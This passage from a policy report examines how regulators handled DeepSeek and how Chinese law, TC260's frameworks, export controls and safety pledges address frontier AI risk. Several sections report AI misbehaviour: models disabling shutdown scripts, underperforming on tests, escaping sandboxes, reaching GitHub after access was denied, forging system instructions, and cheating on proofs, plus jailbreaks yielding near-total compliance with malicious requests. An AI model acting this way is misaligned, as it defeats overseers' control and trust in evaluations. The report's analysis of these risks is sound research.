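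The PIPC found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without consent. It had sent the full text of prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company owned by ByteDance. DeepSeek said it needed the company for security and to improve the service, but the PIPC saw no need to send the prompts. The service also had no age check, although its terms excluded children under 14. DeepSeek's privacy policy allowed it to collect "keystroke patterns and rhythms". DeepSeek said this wording came from an early draft and that it had never collected such data.

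DeepSeek fixed most of this during the inspection. On 17 March it let users keep their prompts out of training, and on 28 March it submitted a privacy policy in Korean. It added an age check, repaired security faults, and on 10 April stopped sending prompts to Volcano Engine. The PIPC published its findings on 24 April with a list of corrections, including the deletion of data already transferred. DeepSeek accepted the list, and the app returned on 28 April, about ten weeks after it disappeared. The corrections became legally binding, and the PIPC planned to inspect at least twice a year.

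The PIPC wanted DeepSeek to have a legal basis for sending data abroad and to give users honest notice. A company can do both without moving its servers, and none of the corrections that Christakis and Raj describe required DeepSeek to keep Korean data out of China.

### Greece's order and Berlin's request to the app stores

Greece's data protection authority asked for even less. On 21 May 2025 it ordered DeepSeek to appoint a representative in the EU, which the GDPR's Article 27 requires of foreign companies that serve Europeans and which DeepSeek had lacked for months. A week later DeepSeek reported that it had hired Prighter, a Vienna firm that does this work for foreign companies, and the authority closed that part of its investigation the next day.

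On 6 May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner told DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from German stores, stop transferring data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for transfers outside the EU. The EU has never recognised China's data protection as adequate, so in the commissioner's view DeepSeek had to show that Europeans' data enjoyed equivalent protection there. DeepSeek did not comply.

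On 27 June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act. That article lets anyone notify a hosting company of illegal material. The company must review the notice but decides for itself whether to act, even when the notice comes from a public authority. Both companies declined to remove the app, Christakis reports in a follow-up to the study (*DeepSeek and the China data question*).

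The legal argument may also have been wrong. Europe's data protection authorities have agreed guidelines under which the rules on transfers do not apply when a foreign company collects data directly from users, as DeepSeek does through its chatbot. Christakis thinks the duty to keep data secure would have been a firmer basis, and the Garante had relied on that duty in January. Apple and Google had therefore received a notice that rested on a disputed point of privacy law, with no court ruling on that point and no penalty attached.

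### Bans on government devices

Governments can keep DeepSeek off their own computers without having jurisdiction over the company, because they act as employers and buyers. The US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek on 24 January 2025, and the Pentagon's IT agency blocked it four days later, after staff had used it for about two days. Australia, Taiwan, Belgium, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic banned it from government work during 2025, and Canada and Japan restricted it. India's finance ministry told staff to avoid AI tools generally, naming both ChatGPT and DeepSeek, according to Newsmax's *Governments Turn the Heat Up on DeepSeek* (2026). Some large companies, including Toyota in Japan and Telstra in Australia, followed their governments.

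These bans applied only to governments' own staff and required nothing of DeepSeek. The main reason for them was usually that Chinese law lets the authorities demand data from Chinese companies. DeepSeek could change its app or its privacy policy but not Chinese law, so such a ban gave it little reason to behave differently.

The United States went further after the study appeared. On 24 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. It used a 2018 law on security risks in government supply chains and made the order public in October. The order does not cover national security systems, as ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) notes. But the Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued their own orders, according to Crowell &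 Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). An agency can apply for an exception, and DHS will review the order every year.

The civilian order also covers other companies' products if they were developed using DeepSeek. The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) explains that many federal contractors must now look for such products in what they and their subcontractors supply or use for government work, and report any they find within three business days. An American company that builds a tool on DeepSeek's open weights can therefore lose government customers even if it runs the model in the United States and sends no data to China.

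DHS's concern about data leaving the country does not apply in that case. DHS also warned that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", according to The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*. The evidence for this is mixed. Christakis cites the security company Protect AI, which found no vulnerabilities in the official R1 weights but did find unsafe versions that other people had modified.

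China's foreign ministry called the order an "over-generalization of national security" and promised to protect the rights of Chinese companies, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*. Under the order, American companies and private users can still use DeepSeek outside government work.

### Why DeepSeek cooperated with some regulators

| Action | Legal basis | Demand | DeepSeek's answer | Result |
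|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, data protection authority, January 2025 | GDPR | Explain data collection, storage and training | Withdrew the app; denied that EU law applied | Block, still in force a year later |
| South Korea, PIPC, January–April 2025 | Personal Information Protection Act | Specific corrections | Suspended downloads and made the corrections | App returned after about ten weeks |
| Greece, May 2025 | GDPR, Article 27 | Appoint an EU representative | Appointed one within a week | Investigation of this point closed |
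| Berlin, May–June 2025 | GDPR rules on transfers; then Digital Services Act, Article 16 | Withdraw the app, stop data flows or meet the transfer rules | Did not comply | Apple and Google kept the app |
| Italy, competition authority, December 2025 | Consumer law | Warn users about false answers | Offered commitments | Case closed |
| United States, DHS, July 2026 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | None addressed to DeepSeek | No change could satisfy the order directly | Ban on civilian agency systems |

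In the cases up to January 2026, Christakis and Raj see selective engagement by DeepSeek, which cooperated quickly in Korea but was reluctant to in Europe. They mapped regulators' actions by country and compared how quickly and fully DeepSeek responded, using public material that included regulators' decisions and press releases, successive versions of DeepSeek's privacy policy, and press and law-firm reports. They attribute the difference to the PIPC's reputation for tough enforcement, Korea's stricter rules on local representatives, and the value of the Korean market to DeepSeek.

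The PIPC's reputation is a plausible reason. In a case about the payment company Kakao Pay, it had ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. But the Garante also had a reputation, having blocked ChatGPT in 2023 and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, a month before it wrote to DeepSeek. DeepSeek had no office in either country, so each regulator's main threat was to restrict the app in its own market.

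The timing weakens the second reason. Korea tightened its rules on representatives in April 2025, after DeepSeek had suspended the app, appointed a representative and made many of the repairs. The stricter rules also apply to foreign companies that already have a business in Korea, and DeepSeek had not even registered a representative there when the inquiry began.

Market size does not obviously favour Korea either. Italy has more people than South Korea, and the EU has more than eight times as many. DeepSeek's chatbot was free in both places. Korea may still have been worth more to the company, perhaps because more Korean developers would pay for its API, but Christakis and Raj suggest this tentatively and give no revenue figures.

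The regulators' demands explain more of the results. DeepSeek did what the Greek authority wanted within a week, and it settled with another European regulator, Italy's competition authority, by agreeing to warnings and promising better training. The PIPC's list of demands was longer, but DeepSeek could meet them. Berlin's regulator wanted proof that data would have equivalent protection in China, or an end to the transfers. Without that proof, DeepSeek would have had to move its servers or leave Germany. A small company that wanted to stay in as many markets as possible with the least effort would have responded in much the same way.

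The Garante's first letter does not fit this explanation, because it only asked questions, which would have taken little effort to answer. DeepSeek may have been unprepared. The letter arrived the week the app became famous, and according to the study the company had fewer than 200 employees. It changed course in both regions at almost the same time, publishing its European privacy section on 14 February and suspending the Korean app on 15 February. It seems more likely that the company was learning from a bad start than that it chose Korea over Europe.

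The difference between the regions is also smaller than the study suggests. Christakis and Raj write that European users, unlike Koreans, could not refuse to have their data used for training. In the follow-up, Christakis reports that the privacy policy gives EU users this right and that the terms of use mention a setting for it. Both texts discuss the policy of 22 December 2025, so the follow-up appears to correct the study. Christakis adds that European authorities still have to find a way to check that DeepSeek honours the right.

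The PIPC's reputation could still have been a cause. Authorities in Ireland and Croatia also sent DeepSeek questions, but the study reports no outcome for either, which leaves five requests to compare. The Korean request combined a feared regulator with a manageable list of demands. Separating the effects of reputation and manageability would require a case where a regulator without much reputation made a narrow demand, or a feared one made a burdensome demand.

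### Worldwide use over the same period

Christakis and Raj also conclude that regulation partly succeeded in slowing DeepSeek's spread in the West but failed elsewhere. Their main figure is a 960% rise in downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face in the nine months after R1's release, reported by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body.

That figure counts downloads of model files, which mostly developers use in their software, whereas the privacy cases concerned the chatbot. An engineer in Italy could download R1 and run it on her own computer without sending DeepSeek any prompts, and the Garante's order did not prevent this. A rise in downloads is therefore weak evidence that the privacy authorities failed to achieve their aims.

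Microsoft estimates DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba, 43% in Russia and between 11% and 18% in parts of Africa, with low shares in Europe and North America. Microsoft sells competing services and has banned its own employees from using DeepSeek, so its estimates deserve some caution. In Belarus, Cuba and Russia, sanctions and other restrictions keep many American services out. Microsoft cites price and Chinese phones with DeepSeek already installed as reasons for its use in Africa.

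The low shares in the West do not show that regulation worked there either, because Europeans and Americans could already use ChatGPT and several other good chatbots, and many might have ignored DeepSeek anyway. Comparing usage in Italy, where the Garante blocked the service, with usage in Germany, where the app stayed in the stores, would give better evidence, but the study does not do this. The worldwide figures do support the narrower claim that DeepSeek had bargaining power. It had plenty of users in places beyond European regulators' reach, so it could refuse an expensive demand and still grow.

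### What the regulators did not ask for

Almost all of these actions concerned personal data, the accuracy of what DeepSeek told its users, or the security of government information. None of the regulators asked DeepSeek to test whether a model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks before releasing it, to publish a safety framework, or to withhold weights. DeepSeek satisfied the PIPC and continued to release its models in the same way as before.

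A few measures concerned the models themselves. DeepSeek's promises to Italy's competition authority covered training, but they were meant to reduce false answers, which does not make a model less able to help with an attack. The Korean setting for prompts changed whose data could be used in training, but not what the finished model could do. Under US Department of Energy rules, the University of Idaho banned DeepSeek's downloadable weights from department-owned devices in August 2025, and the DHS order of 2026 applied a similar ban to products built with them. Those bans control where Americans may use a model, but the weights remain public.

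Privacy remedies also do little about weaknesses in the weights. Running a DeepSeek model on one's own servers keeps prompts out of China, but it does not make the model more likely to refuse dangerous requests. Christakis reports that when CAISI ran the weights on its own machines and used well-known tricks to get past refusals, DeepSeek's models complied with 94–100% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 5–12% for the American models tested. The corrections on the PIPC's list would not have changed this result.

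The AI Office's information requests of August 2026 are the closest European regulators have come to asking about such weaknesses. If DeepSeek was among the unnamed Chinese recipients and had to produce safety tests and internal records, that would be a much greater burden than appointing a representative in Vienna or adding a banner in Italian.

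## What Chinese law requires of the laboratories

China's own regulators can demand training records and test results from any laboratory in the country and can order it to suspend its service. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, handles most of this oversight. China has no general AI law, so the CAC relies on several sets of measures, each written for one kind of service or problem. Two groups of legal scholars have proposed a general law that would make developers manage "extreme" risks, including loss of control. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, it is unclear whether the government will take this up.

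### Rules for services offered to the public

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to companies that let the public in mainland China generate text, images, audio or video, and they impose duties at four stages:

- In training, the company must use lawfully obtained data, respect intellectual property, and give clear rules to the people who annotate the data.
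- Before launch, it must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Practically any popular chatbot could.
- After launch, it must stop illegal output, retrain the model to prevent a repeat, and report the matter to the authorities.
- During an inspection, it must explain where its training data came from, how much there was, how people annotated it, and how the algorithm works.

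These duties apply only to companies that offer a service, but regulators can use them to examine how a company trained the underlying model, as Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express.

The security assessment mostly tests the content of a model's answers. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, set out the method in a technical document in early 2024, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The company must ask its model at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer.

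American and European laws set no comparable pass mark for a chatbot. But the 31 risks listed in the 2024 document have little to do with the dangers that Western safety frameworks cover. The first group consists of political and moral offences such as inciting subversion or spreading obscenity. The others concern discrimination, unfair business practices, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The list does not include helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid.

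Since September 2025, Chinese law has required services to put a visible or audible label on AI-generated content that could mislead people, and a hidden label in the file's metadata. The same rules require social media platforms to check for the hidden label and warn users when they find one.

Since 15 July 2026, further rules have covered human-like services, such as chatbots that act as a friend or romantic partner. The CAC's December 2025 draft would have required providers to remind users that they were talking to a machine, prompt them to take a break after two hours, and bring in a human when someone threatened suicide. TC260 made a technical standard for these services one of its priorities for 2026. Such rules could protect users from harm, but they do not address a model's ability to carry out a cyberattack.

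### Where the duties stop

The Interim Measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train a model, give it access to the laboratory's computers and use it to write code for months without filing anything under these rules. This gap is large because the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 happened during tests, before any public launch. Services that a laboratory sells only to foreigners are also exempt.

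Open weights are harder to classify. Zhao thinks publishing them may not clearly count as providing a service. The resulting gap in regulation is smaller when a company also uses the same model in a Chinese chatbot, because it must then assess the chatbot. But that assessment covers the hosted version with its filters, not the downloadable weights.

According to AI Safety in China, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University argue that China has no adequate way to assess the risks of open models or track where they spread. They propose a permanent assessment centre and three tiers of risk, with the top tier for highly capable models that could do serious harm in malicious hands. They do not think open models urgently need regulation yet, but say a jump in capability could quickly change that.

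In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that an outside evaluator with an employee's level of access follow a model throughout its training. Chinese regulators have no equivalent, and Zhao points out that American law does not require such an evaluator either.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

TC260 addresses the more extreme dangers in a separate series of documents. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), written under the CAC's direction with companies and research institutes, is guidance, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. The framework also gives outside evaluators no right to enter a laboratory.

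The preface treats self-improvement as something already under way. TC260 writes that AI is showing a "self-accelerating" tendency, in which models optimise themselves and recursively improve, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of this escape human prediction and control. Among the weaknesses of models, the committee lists taking system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, actively deceiving evaluators, hiding real abilities and refusing users' instructions. A box in the text gives three examples, which TC260 attributes only to industry reports:

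- models that received an order to shut down and kept working by altering or disabling the shutdown script;
- models that recognised a test and deliberately did worse, or disguised what they had done, to get a better verdict;
- models that broke out of an isolated test environment and into real outside systems to raise their scores.

TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt a model and to trust its safety test results. One of the framework's five principles is to prevent loss of human control over AI, and it calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

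The earlier versions were vaguer. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) treated loss of control as a future ethical problem, in which AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize power from humans. It had no system for grading risks. Version 2.0, of September 2025, added one and sorted risks more finely, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) interpreted version 2.0 as showing growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. The main advance in version 3.0 is that it describes specific misbehaviour by existing models that a developer can test for.

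Version 3.0 grades risk by a system's setting, its capability and the scale of its use. Western safety frameworks mostly set their thresholds by dangerous capability alone. Under Version 3.0, a powerful model that a laboratory has not yet released would score high on capability but low on scale, and perhaps on setting too, even though the developer can still withhold it at that stage.

The framework has separate guidelines for model developers, application builders, operators and users. According to Zhao, developers should validate safety during training and afterwards. The longest appendix concerns agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. TC260 lists the familiar weaknesses of open models, but it also criticises closed models because their makers alone set the safety rules and outsiders can hardly audit them.

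### Foreign and Chinese ideas in the framework

The three examples in the box closely match foreign findings. Palisade Research, an American group, reported in 2025 that an OpenAI model edited a script meant to shut it down. Apollo Research in London found in 2024 that an Anthropic model deliberately did badly on arithmetic tests when good results would have led to restrictions. The third example fits the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, two months before TC260 published.

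Chinese laboratories have seen some similar behaviour, but Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, read their technical papers from 2026 and found none that reported a model breaking into someone else's systems. So TC260 almost certainly had the American cases in mind. This is stronger evidence of foreign influence, through the regulator, than anything in DeepSeek's own policy. That influence depended on American companies publishing their failures.

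Other parts of the framework reflect Chinese priorities. TC260 calls innovation and development the "first priority". It counts illegal output, which in China includes political speech, among the risks of models. It also lists foreign export controls as a safety risk, because a country that monopolises a technology could cut off China's supply of chips and software. It looks to the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization for international cooperation. Twenty-nine countries, none of them a major Western democracy, founded that organization in July 2026.

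The shared vocabulary has continued to spread. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh 2026) calls for dangerous-capability tests before deployment and capability thresholds set in advance. Zeng Yi directs an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh works at the University of Cambridge. Contributors came from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax, but not from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai. The report came out in November, too late to have shaped Framework 3.0. It does not represent the companies' positions, but it shows that staff at several large developers have worked through these ideas with foreigners.

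On 30 September, Zeng also wrote in *Study Times*, a newspaper for Communist Party officials, that nobody should deploy artificial superintelligence until scientists have confirmed that humans can control it. Colville thinks many of the ideas in the article will be new to its readers.

### The draft export restrictions

The tighter export controls that newspapers had reported in July 2026 appeared in draft on 16 October. The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies that the state bans from export or allows to be exported only under licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Beijing law firm, counts six bans and 17 licence requirements among the AI entries.

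One export ban would cover AI that writes malicious code and alters it to escape detection, if the AI meets certain technical thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), others would cover high-performance agents for such systems, and models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law. AI that helps people find software vulnerabilities would need a licence, perhaps because both defenders and attackers use it.

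The licence requirement for large models would affect the leading laboratories most. It would apply to their weights, source code, architecture and training methods if a model met any one of three tests, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) compares with existing models:

- The developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it. No released Chinese model had reached this by 20 October, and the largest were at about 2 × 10^25.
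- It has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did, including Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in public evaluations of overall performance, specialised skills, usage, safety, training efficiency or other qualities.

The compute test uses the same threshold as California's SB 53 and a 2023 American executive order. The ministry said it had consulted international practice, so it probably took the number from American rules. The parameter test suits Chinese developers better, because their mixture-of-experts models use little compute for their size. It will also cover more of them over time. Alibaba announced in September that it planned models of five to ten trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

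A top-ten ranking is a poor measure of danger. The draft names no ranking body, existing rankings often disagree, and a model could fall under the controls because its laboratory made it unusually safe.

In answers to reporters, the Commerce Ministry justified the AI controls mainly by the risk that terrorists or other non-state actors could obtain tools for attacking sensitive systems. That reasoning fits the ban on malicious code, but ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models are mainly there to protect Chinese intellectual property. The exemptions support this view. The rules would not cover technology already in the public domain, and new open-source releases would get an automatic licence, so developers could publish as soon as they had reported the release. A government worried mainly about misuse would be unlikely to make open release so easy, because it is the only form of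 release that cannot be reversed.

The table shows how the rules on public services and the draft on exports would treat the same large model.

| What the laboratory does | Interim Measures | Draft export rules |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a chatbot for the public in mainland China | Apply | No export |
| Uses the model only inside the company in China | Exempt | No export |
| Publishes new open weights | Unclear | Automatic licence |
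| Sells API access to customers abroad | Exempt | Outside the rules |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Exempt for foreign users | Licence, possibly automatic |
| Gives a foreign company the weights to run privately | Exempt | Licence |

None of the proposed bans and licences had taken effect by early December. The comment period ended on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the measures as a proposal on 3 December. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) reports that the ministries have not yet decided their scope.

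Since 16 October, however, companies have had to register with the Commerce Ministry before selling any of the 40 technologies abroad, licensing them for use abroad or passing control of them to a foreign owner. This requirement lasts until the new catalogue takes effect. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing, according to an account run by the state broadcaster and quoted in ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. State media had an interest in reassuring the industry, but the companies did complete registration within a week.

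Registration gives Beijing a new checkpoint before publication, which it so far seems to use to collect commercial information. According to ChinaTalk, the form covers the recipient, the type of technology, the user, the intended use and the level of secrecy. An official could not learn from these answers how the model behaved in a dangerous-capability test. The draft could even make releases less careful for a while, because a laboratory with a very large model has a reason to publish it before the rules become final. Beijing could later stop an open release on safety grounds by withdrawing the automatic licence, without writing a new law.

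### Reporting incidents and software vulnerabilities

The National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures, in force since November 2025, require most companies to report a serious incident to the authorities within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure to do so within one hour. California, by comparison, gives frontier developers 15 days in most cases. The Chinese measures do not require companies to tell the public, though Colville notes that American federal law has no general requirement to do so either.

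Under the measures, an incident is graded by the damage it causes, such as a leak of personal information on a million people or direct losses of 5 million yuan (about $700,000). A model that broke into a foreign company's servers might well qualify. One that deceived its evaluators or resisted shutdown inside the laboratory might not, because it would have caused no such damage, yet other developers could learn most from near misses of that kind. This gap is common. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

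China has regulated software vulnerabilities more strictly since September 2021. A company must report a flaw in its own product to the industry ministry within two days. People who find flaws generally may not publish them before a fix is available, and may not give unpublished ones to foreigners other than the product's maker. AI models now find many such flaws, so the rules now apply to the laboratories as finders of flaws as well as makers of software.

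Z.ai used to publish a list of vulnerabilities that its GLM-5.3 model had found, and said the list included only those already public. It later took the list down, and its website now says that future findings will appear in state vulnerability databases. Colville takes this as a sign that laboratories can disclose only what the government allows. The timing and the new wording fit that reading, though neither Z.ai nor the government has described an order. Withholding unrepaired flaws can also be justified on safety grounds, since attackers could use them. But if the list contained only public flaws, removing it protected nobody, and outsiders lost an easy way to follow what a Chinese model could do.

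The laboratories can still publish a good deal about misbehaviour in training. DeepSeek has revealed the most. Its technical papers report that a model found another way to reach GitHub, a code-sharing site, after the company denied it access. The model also tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its training systems, but did not mention that the model tends to look outside the test environment for answers. In August the American start-up Frontier Security tested Kimi K3 in an environment that accidentally allowed access to a few websites, and the model immediately went to GitHub. MiniMax has written openly about models that cheat on mathematical proofs, but not about whether they try to leave their test environments.

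These companies all work under the same national rules, so much of the difference between them must come from their own choices. The law matters more after a serious incident. Hugging Face, the victim of OpenAI's break-in, made it public before OpenAI published its own account. In China both the developer and the victim would report to the authorities, and Colville considers either one less likely to go public. The absence of such a case from Chinese papers is therefore only weak evidence that none has occurred.

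### Safety as a compliance duty

In its account of the July 2026 Shanghai conference, the Asia Society described Chinese laboratories as treating safety mainly as a regulatory requirement. That description fits most of these rules. Graylin and colleagues add that developers found the existing rules burdensome. A laboratory in that position would spend its limited testing time on the content questions it must pass before launch.

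That month, a research centre under the industry ministry also began recruiting companies for a new benchmark with six parts: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Loss of control is not one of them. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories. TC260's 2024 document has the same numbers, so the benchmark may well build on that list.

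Other evidence counts against the finding. In February the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the same ministry, had added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its own benchmark, though the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new subjects. DeepSeek's reports of misbehaviour went beyond what the Interim Measures require. Graylin's conversations took place before TC260 published Framework 3.0, so his view that loss-of-control proposals were unlikely to gain regulators' support may be out of date.

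The finding probably still describes most laboratories, because the binding rules have changed much less than the guidance. But a company that follows its regulator's tests will start testing its models for deception or help with cyberattacks once the pre-launch assessment covers them, whether or not its managers care about these risks. Industry pledges cannot bring about such testing in the same way, because companies do not have to sign them.

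Guidance has become law-like in China before. TC260's document on chatbot content was only a technical reference in 2024, but companies used it to prepare for the CAC's assessment, and it became the basis of a national standard within two years. TC260 followed the first framework with a plan for the standards needed to implement it. In March 2026 it set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, with deputies from the police ministry's research institute and the national cybersecurity emergency team. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for work on frontier risks before they emerge and for countries to recognise one another's test results.

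The group's published priorities for 2026 include risk grading, agents and safeguards, and TC260 has already issued a practice guide on using agents securely. The list has no separate item for dangerous-capability tests of new models. Even if the group added one, a standard tied to the Interim Measures would apply only to services for the Chinese public. A laboratory could still skip the tests and publish the weights of a model it had never offered in a Chinese chatbot, unless the CAC extended the assessment to open releases or the Commerce Ministry required test results for its export licences.

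## Voluntary commitments and company safety frameworks

A developer can also promise to run safety tests that no law requires. A Chinese laboratory can adopt a Western practice this way without any foreign government enforcing it. Published safety frameworks are the easiest such practice to trace into China. American companies began publishing them in 2023, a few Chinese companies joined the scheme through an international pledge from 2024, and DeepSeek published its own framework in December 2026.

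### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The first sixteen signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among them. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. MiniMax and 01.AI, a Beijing start-up, signed later.

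The signatories promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training. They would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable and explain how they planned to keep their models below those thresholds. If they could not keep a model below a threshold, they would not develop or deploy it. They also agreed to publish frameworks covering all of this before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but none of the three Chinese signatories met that deadline.

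Companies set risk thresholds in advance because a developer that has just finished an expensive model has a strong incentive to conclude that the model is safe enough. A threshold published a year earlier is harder to dismiss. But under the Seoul commitments each company chooses its own thresholds, and nobody can penalise a company that ignores them.

### The Industry Alliance's commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The alliance is an industry consortium guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and ByteDance's cloud company signed, as did all three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments. Moonshot and StepFun were not on the first list of signatories.

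| Subject | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Industry Alliance commitments, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Assign roles and enough resources | Name a leader for safety and set up a specialised team |
| Testing | Assess severe risks before deployment and, where appropriate, during training | Red-team models before a release or update, with priority for reliability in fields such as healthcare, finance and law |
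| Thresholds | Set levels at which severe risks become intolerable | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Response to a crossed threshold | Follow a set process; in the extreme, do not develop or deploy | None |
| Publication | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Disclose safety measures and each model's abilities and limits |
| Outside evaluators | Consider their results; explain any role they have | None |
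| Security | Protect unreleased weights | Protect training data, user data and infrastructure |
| Open-source models | No separate promise | Adopt "appropriate safety measures" |
| Research | Study the risks; apply AI to global problems | The same, with agents and robots as named subjects |

The largest omission is the promise to stop. A "baseline" could work much like a threshold, but the signatories do not have to publish their baselines, connect them to severe harm, or take any specific action when a model falls short. A company could also satisfy the testing clause by checking whether a model gives sound medical advice, without testing whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

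The Chinese text is more detailed on ordinary security. Signatories promise to watch for data poisoning, in which an attacker adds harmful material to the training data, and to run regular simulated attacks on their own infrastructure. The open-source clause is vague, but most Chinese laboratories release their models this way, and the Seoul commitments do not treat open-source release separately.

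Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, concludes that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones, because the two contain similar promises and sometimes identical language. This is convincing, since the Chinese text came seven months later and the organisers of the Seoul summit had already contacted Chinese companies. Singer sees similar domestic branding in 2023, when China announced a Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on AI risk drawn up for a British summit. Officials may prefer a local version to a foreign document because an idea with Chinese roots has more lasting legitimacy in Chinese politics.

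He suggests that red lines were left out because the government wanted to encourage AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. If so, the safety measures that were not carried over to China were the ones that might have slowed the industry.

A pledge from this alliance can still matter more than a similar one in the West. In 2019 and 2020 its working groups made recommendations that later formed the basis of Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Two years after the 2024 commitments, dangerous-capability tests have not become part of such rules and remain in guidance such as Framework 3.0.

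### Red and yellow lines from Shanghai

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI supplied much of what the alliance had left out. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, first published in July 2025, is a guide for any developer of general-purpose models. It covers risks including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

The framework sets two limits for each risk: a red line, which marks an intolerable outcome, and a lower yellow line, which serves as an early warning. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can deploy it with routine monitoring. If the model crosses the yellow line, the developer should add safeguards and limit deployment. If it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend deployment or even development. Evaluators assign a model to a zone based on what it can do, who might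 misuse it, and where it will run, so the same model could be in a lower zone when offered through a controlled service than when released for download.

The two organisations also applied the method to leading Chinese and American models of mid-2025. They found that none had crossed a red line, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and they could not rule out that most were also in it for biological and chemical risks. The exercise gave Chinese laboratories a worked example in Chinese, from a state-backed institution they already knew. By December 2026 the framework had reached version 2.0, and DeepSeek's policy refers to the framework's red-line categories, according to ChinaTechNews.

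### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its "systemic risk management policy" in the Transparency Center of its website. ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* reports passages in which DeepSeek writes that a growing body of research suggests frontier models may already be capable of causing systemic consequences. The company treats "systemic risk" and "frontier risk" as synonyms, and says it will manage these risks throughout a model's life.

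The policy covers four areas: cyberattacks; chemical and biological hazards; harmful manipulation, such as mass persuasion and deception; and loss of control, which includes models that copy or improve themselves. DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model then available and with the leading closed models it can reach through an API. It does this separately for each area because a model with an average overall ranking could still be the best in the world at writing malware.

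| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for release |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | DeepSeek may run a hosted service and publish the weights under standard procedures |
| L2 | Equal to or above the best open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, safeguards and approval; for the weights, also a test without server-side filters, consideration of a phased release, and the ethics committee's consent |
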